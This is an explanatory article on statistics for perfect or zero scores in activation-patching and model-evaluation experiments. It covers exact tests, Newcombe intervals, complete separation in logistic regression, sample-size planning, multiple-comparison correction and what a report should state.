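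How strongly a perfect score supports the general router depends heavily on how often a patch would succeed by luck. If a patch without the right mechanism would still produce the predicted answer half the time, as can happen when only two answers are possible, three successes favour the general router by only 8 to 1, while ten favour it by 1,024 to 1. The calculation also assumes that successes are independent, so fifty items with the same new pair of words could provide little more evidence than one.

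A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses that someone has proposed. Testing new contexts can rule out a map that has memorised names or a subspace that fits two words, but another mechanism may also predict success in every context. The XOR network has no new inputs to try, so only a different kind of intervention could distinguish the two algorithms.

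## How should a 0% or 100% result be compared and reported?

A score of 50 of 50 is hard to interpret without a control. Suppose activations from matched donors restore the right answer in 50 of 50 trials, and activations from random donors do so in 0 of 50. Each rate has its own confidence interval, but the claim that matching matters is about the difference between the two rates. The method for comparing the rates depends on whether both conditions used the same items.

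### Different items in each condition

Suppose the researcher divided 100 prompts at random into two groups of 50, one for each kind of donor. Fisher's exact test asks how often the division alone would produce such a result. If the donors made no difference, the same 50 prompts would have succeeded in either group. There are C(100, 50), or about 10²⁹, ways to choose the group with matched donors. Only one puts all the successes in that group, and only one puts them all in the other. The two-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the donors made no difference, is therefore

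p = 2 / C(100, 50) ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁹

The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference. Newcombe's interval does, by combining the Wilson limits of the two rates. If l₁ is the lower limit for the first rate and u₂ the upper limit for the second, the lower limit for the difference is

(p̂₁ − p̂₂) − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

Here both squared distances are 0.0713², so the lower limit is 1 − 0.101, or 89.9 percentage points, and the upper limit is 100. Subtracting one Wilson limit from the other would give a lower limit of only 85.7 points, because it puts both rates at their least favourable limits at once. The Wald interval for the difference would have zero width. Newcombe compared eleven methods and found that his had better coverage than any of the simple ones, according to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*.

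A p-value of 10⁻²⁹ rules out an unlucky division of the prompts, but the probability of a mistake in the patching code is far higher than 10⁻²⁹. Reporting "p < 0.001" with the interval is enough.

### The same items in both conditions

Patching experiments can usually run every recipient prompt under both conditions. McNemar's test then uses only the discordant pairs, the prompts on which the conditions give different results. If neither condition is better, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The exact version of the test doubles the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. When all 50 pairs favour the matched donor,

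p = 2 × 0.5⁵⁰ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵

The paired version of Newcombe's interval adds a term for the correlation between conditions. The formula in *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* sets this term to 0 when every trial in a condition has the same result, so the interval is again 89.9 to 100 points.

With one independent item, the exact p-value is 2 × 0.5 = 1. With five items that all favour the patch it is 0.063, and with six it is 0.031, so six is the minimum for p < 0.05. Sandoval ran what was almost certainly one prompt 1,000 times. Counting those runs as separate pairs would give a p-value of about 10⁻³⁰¹ instead of 1. One prompt can't show whether the patch helps more prompts than it harms, so a p-value of 1 doesn't mean that the patch had no effect on that prompt.

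Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious. At the 5% level, its false-positive rate was barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. They prefer a mid-p version, whose false-positive rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined, though it isn't guaranteed to do so in others. When every discordant pair favors the same condition, the mid-p value is half the exact p-value. Five such pairs are enough for p < 0.05, and a single pair gives p = 0.5.

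Both versions assume independent pairs. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) compares two ways of controlling a robot, with three pairs of runs for each starting scene. It relies on a bootstrap that resamples whole scenes, because McNemar's test would treat the repeats as independent. If every pair favoured the same method, the bootstrap interval would have zero width, so it would be better to count one pair per scene and use the exact test.

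Statistical software can also produce the same zero-width interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, offers Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals for single scores, but with each paired test it reports a bootstrap interval for the average difference. When one score is 50 of 50 and the other is 0 of 50, that interval runs from 100 to 100 points.

### Three disagreements in 542 tasks

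Comparing two ordinary accuracies can hide a result of exactly 0% or 100%. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) studied the parser, the software that converts a model's written request for a tool into a call. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with a faulty parser and once with a repaired one, and changed nothing else. During training, the faulty parser led to 10 tool calls and the repaired one to 16,844. They then gave both models the same 542 programming tasks.

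The model trained with the faulty parser solved 430 tasks and the other solved 427. The two models disagreed on three tasks, and the first solved all three. However, the exact McNemar p-value is 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, and Wang and Sang do not interpret the difference as harm. When they repeated one evaluation of a model during training, the result differed by two tasks, so a difference of three is unremarkable.

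An interval for the difference between the parsers can be built from a 97.5% Clopper-Pearson interval for each kind of disagreement. The interval is 0% to 0.81% for disagreements that favor the repaired parser (0 of 542) and 0.09% to 1.79% for those that favor the other parser (3 of 542). Using 97.5% for each ensures that both intervals contain the true rates at least 95% of the time. The resulting interval for the repaired parser's advantage runs from 0 − 1.79 = −1.79 to 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72 percentage points. It accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. A claim about which parser is better for training would still rest on one training run per parser, however many tasks the models attempt.

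In a second evaluation, the models had to call the tool themselves. Both solved 248 tasks, and each solved 16 that the other missed. The p-value is 1, but the interval for the difference in scores runs from −3.47 to 3.47 points. This result is therefore weaker evidence of equal ability than the first, where the scores differed but the models rarely disagreed.

### Infinite estimates in logistic regression

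Researchers who want to account for several factors at once, such as the donor, the layer and the prompt's length, often use logistic regression. With a single factor x, which is 1 for matched donors and 0 for random ones, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · x

The usual method chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most probable, but when the results are 50 of 50 and 0 of 50, no finite coefficients maximize that probability. If β₀ = −5 and β₁ = 10, the data have a probability of 51%. Doubling both coefficients raises this to 99.5%, and doubling them again gives 99.99998%. The fit keeps improving as β₁ grows, so the estimate is infinite. Statisticians call this complete separation because x perfectly separates the successes from the failures.

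Software may not report the problem. In *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, Kosmidis and Firth (2018) estimated the strength of basketball teams from early-season results. The Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. R's standard function gave them a strength of −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845 and no warning. A test based on these numbers gives no evidence that the teams differ, although the Spurs had won 13 of 17. Fisher's test on the two records, which ignores which opponents each team played, gives a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

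Firth's penalty makes the estimates finite. In a comparison of two groups, it is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to each group (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021, *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*). The rates of 100% and 0% become 50.5/51 = 99.0% and 0.5/51 = 1.0%, and the estimate of β₁ becomes 9.2. The penalty pulls estimated rates toward one half, which biases predicted probabilities when events are rare. The resulting intervals also fail for extreme effects. If the true rates were 99.995% and 0.005%, β₁ would be about 20, but with 50 trials per condition, no Wald-type interval can extend above about 13.

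A Bayesian analysis states its assumption as a prior. Gelman, Jakulin and colleagues (2008), in *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models*, recommend a Cauchy distribution with centre 0 and scale 2.5 for each coefficient except the constant term β₀. They argue that changing one factor rarely moves a probability from 1% to 99%. That is reasonable for voting surveys, but researchers often design patching experiments to produce such a change. The Cauchy distribution has long tails and still gives about 17% probability to a shift at least that large in either direction. *On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) proves that the posterior means of the coefficients do not exist under complete separation, so a researcher who uses this prior should report a median and an interval instead.

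A simple comparison of two conditions needs neither method, because Fisher's and McNemar's tests don't require an estimate of β₁. If the design requires a regression, the report should name the penalty or prior, because it determines the size of the estimated effect when separation is complete.

### Planning the number of trials

To show with 95% confidence that a patch fails on fewer than 1% of prompts, a researcher needs at least 299 trials with no failures. A patch with a 1% failure rate would pass all n trials with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 299.

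| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without failure, one-sided 95% limit | Trials without failure, two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

These are independent prompts, so 300 variants of ten templates would not meet the 1% requirement for new templates.

A good patch can also fail the test. In experiments with 299 trials, a patch with a true failure rate of 0.5% has no failures only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% only 74% of the time. Planning for 473 trials and allowing one failure gives the same assurance about the 1% limit, and a patch with a true failure rate of 0.1% then passes 92% of the time. The researcher has to choose this plan in advance, because adding trials only after seeing a failure makes a bad patch more likely to pass.

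The number of trials needed to compare two conditions depends heavily on the size of the effect. Six pairs can be enough if a patch changes every answer. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes two language models that disagreed on 241 questions, split 121 to 120. By its formula, establishing a difference that small would take about 2.4 million questions, which the paper calls "far beyond resolution."

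### Many heads at 0 of 50

Suppose a researcher patches each of the 32 attention heads in a layer, and every head scores 0 successes out of 50. The one-sided upper limit for a head chosen in advance is 5.8%. If the true rates were all just above 5.8%, each head would have a 5% chance of scoring 0, which would make its upper limit too low. If the results were independent, there would be an 81% chance of this happening to at least one of the 32 heads.

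The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the heads, giving each one 0.05/32 = 0.16%. The upper limit becomes

1 − (0.05/32)^(1/50) = 12.1%

The researcher can then be 95% confident in all 32 limits together, even if the heads' results are correlated. For all 1,024 heads in a model with 32 such layers, the limit would be 18.0%. Lowering the limit for 32 heads back to 5.8% takes 108 trials per head instead of 50.

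She doesn't need the correction if she decided beforehand to make a single claim about all 32 heads, and to make it only if every head scored 0. The claim "no head succeeds on more than 5.8% of prompts" would then be wrong only if a head with a higher rate scored 0 of 50, which happens at most 5% of the time. Most studies instead report limits for whichever heads score 0, so they need the correction, which raises the limit to 12.1% here.

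The same correction applies to p-values. Wang and Sang list 27 tests from their study and require p < 0.05/27, or about 0.0019. In one test, a stricter format for tool calls reduced a model's calls to the wrong tool from 22 in 100 to 0. All 22 changes were improvements, so the exact McNemar p-value is 2 × 0.5²², or about 5 × 10⁻⁷, well below the threshold. A gain of 18 solved tasks in 300, with p = 0.0385, was not significant after the correction. Wang and Sang acknowledge that they chose the list of tests afterwards, which helps readers judge how much protection the correction gives.

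### Testing the best intervention on new items

Researchers often try many interventions and report the one with the highest score. Suppose that 1,000 combinations of heads each have a true repair rate of 90%. Any one combination has a 0.5% chance of repairing all 50 prompts in a sample, but if the results are independent, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one will. The researcher would then report 100% with an interval of 92.9% to 100%, which excludes the true rate of 90%. The binomial model doesn't describe a result picked for its high score, and the best of Akarlar's 28 layers is another such result.

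She could apply the Bonferroni correction to all 1,000 combinations, which lowers the one-sided limit for the success rate to 82.0%. Choosing the combination on one set of prompts and testing it once on another is usually better. On 50 new prompts, it would succeed about 45 times, and the ordinary interval would be valid because the new prompts didn't influence the choice. The new prompts should differ in the unit that the claim is about. For example, if the search used one template, held-out prompts from that template can't show whether the combination works on others.

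Perfect scores make selecting components harder as well as less reliable. *RealControlBench* (2026) describes a method that picks the 48 attention heads from which a classifier can most accurately read the relevant information. On one task, hundreds of heads tied for the highest accuracy, so the choice depended on the tie-breaking rule. The paper suggests using harder examples and choosing heads by the effect of intervening on them, measured on held-out data.

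*ObserverBench* (2026) separates these steps. It ranks 784 heads by their attention patterns, disables each of the top 32 on one set of prompts, and fixes a panel of eight. It then tests the panel on 256 other prompts against control heads from the same layers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) uses a similar design on GPT-2 small, selecting five of the model's 144 heads with half of 200 word-copying prompts. On the other half, disabling those heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads.

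None of 1,000 random sets of five heads matched the selected ones. Huang reports this as p = (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1) = 0.001 rather than p = 0, since 1,000 draws can't show that a random set never does as well. The held-out test did not establish that the selected heads are specific to copying (p = 0.078, and p = 0.274 in a larger run planned in advance).

### What to report

For most patching results at 0% or 100%, a few sentences can hold everything a reader needs:

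1. Give the raw counts. "50 of 50" lets readers calculate any interval they prefer, while "100%" could come from three trials.
2. Name the sampling unit, such as the prompt or the template, because the interval applies only to new units of that kind.
3. State how many distinct units there were. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, construct an example with 700 measurements from 10 people. Scoring each person once gives 7 of 10 correct and an interval of 35% to 93%.
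4. Name the method and say whether the limit is one-sided or two-sided, since readers can't tell from the number alone.
5. Report matched controls as counts too, with a test of the difference. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, found that two models rejected 70 of 70 impossible engineering designs and 0 of 70 possible ones. Without the second count, a model that rejected everything would look just as good.
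6. Add a graded measure. GPT-2 small solved 0 of 200 arithmetic problems in Huang's study, so accuracy couldn't fall any further when a head was disabled, but the log-probability of the right answers could.
7. State the mechanism claim in its own sentence, with the evidence for it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, propose a format for claims about models' written reasoning that also suits patching. It labels each step from the evidence to the conclusion as supported, unsupported or assumed.

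The report should also say how the researcher chose the intervention and how many others she tried. An invented example shows the difference. The original sentence might read:

> Patching head 14.3 restored the correct answer in 100% of 1,000 trials (95% CI 99.6–100%), showing that this head compares the two numbers.

Suppose the 1,000 trials were 20 identical greedy runs of 50 prompts. A better version is:

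> Copying the output of head 14.3 from a matched donor restored the correct answer on 50 of 50 held-out prompts, each with a different template (two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval 92.9–100%). Random donors restored it on 3 of the same 50 (exact McNemar test, all 47 discordant pairs favoring matched donors, p < 0.001). With matched donors, the correct answer led by 2.9 logits on average and by at least 0.4 on every prompt. The head was selected from 1,024 heads using 100 other prompts. These results support the claim that the head's output can restore the answer on prompts of this kind. The experiment did not test whether the head compares the numbers or passes on the result of a comparison.

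The new version is much longer and its interval is wider, but readers can now see that the evidence comes from 50 prompts, that an unmatched activation rarely works, and that the comparison is only a hypothesis.

### When to leave out the interval

A score needs no confidence interval if it isn't an estimate. Examples are a baseline of 0% on questions chosen because the model got them wrong, a score on every input in a small domain, and an exact score on a fixed benchmark, such as the one from Canesse and colleagues, if the claim is limited to that benchmark.

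Researchers who test a complete set of questions can still report an interval if they explain what it means. *Performance of Cloud-Hosted Large Vision-Language Models on the Japanese National Examination* tests models on every question from the chosen exams and reports Wilson intervals. It treats the questions as a sample of what the models could be asked, and it counts each question once although every model answered it three times. Readers who care only about those exams don't need the intervals.

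With only one independent unit, it is also better to omit the interval and write "The patch corrected the answer to this prompt". One sentence should explain each omission, so that readers don't take a missing interval as a claim of certainty about untested cases.
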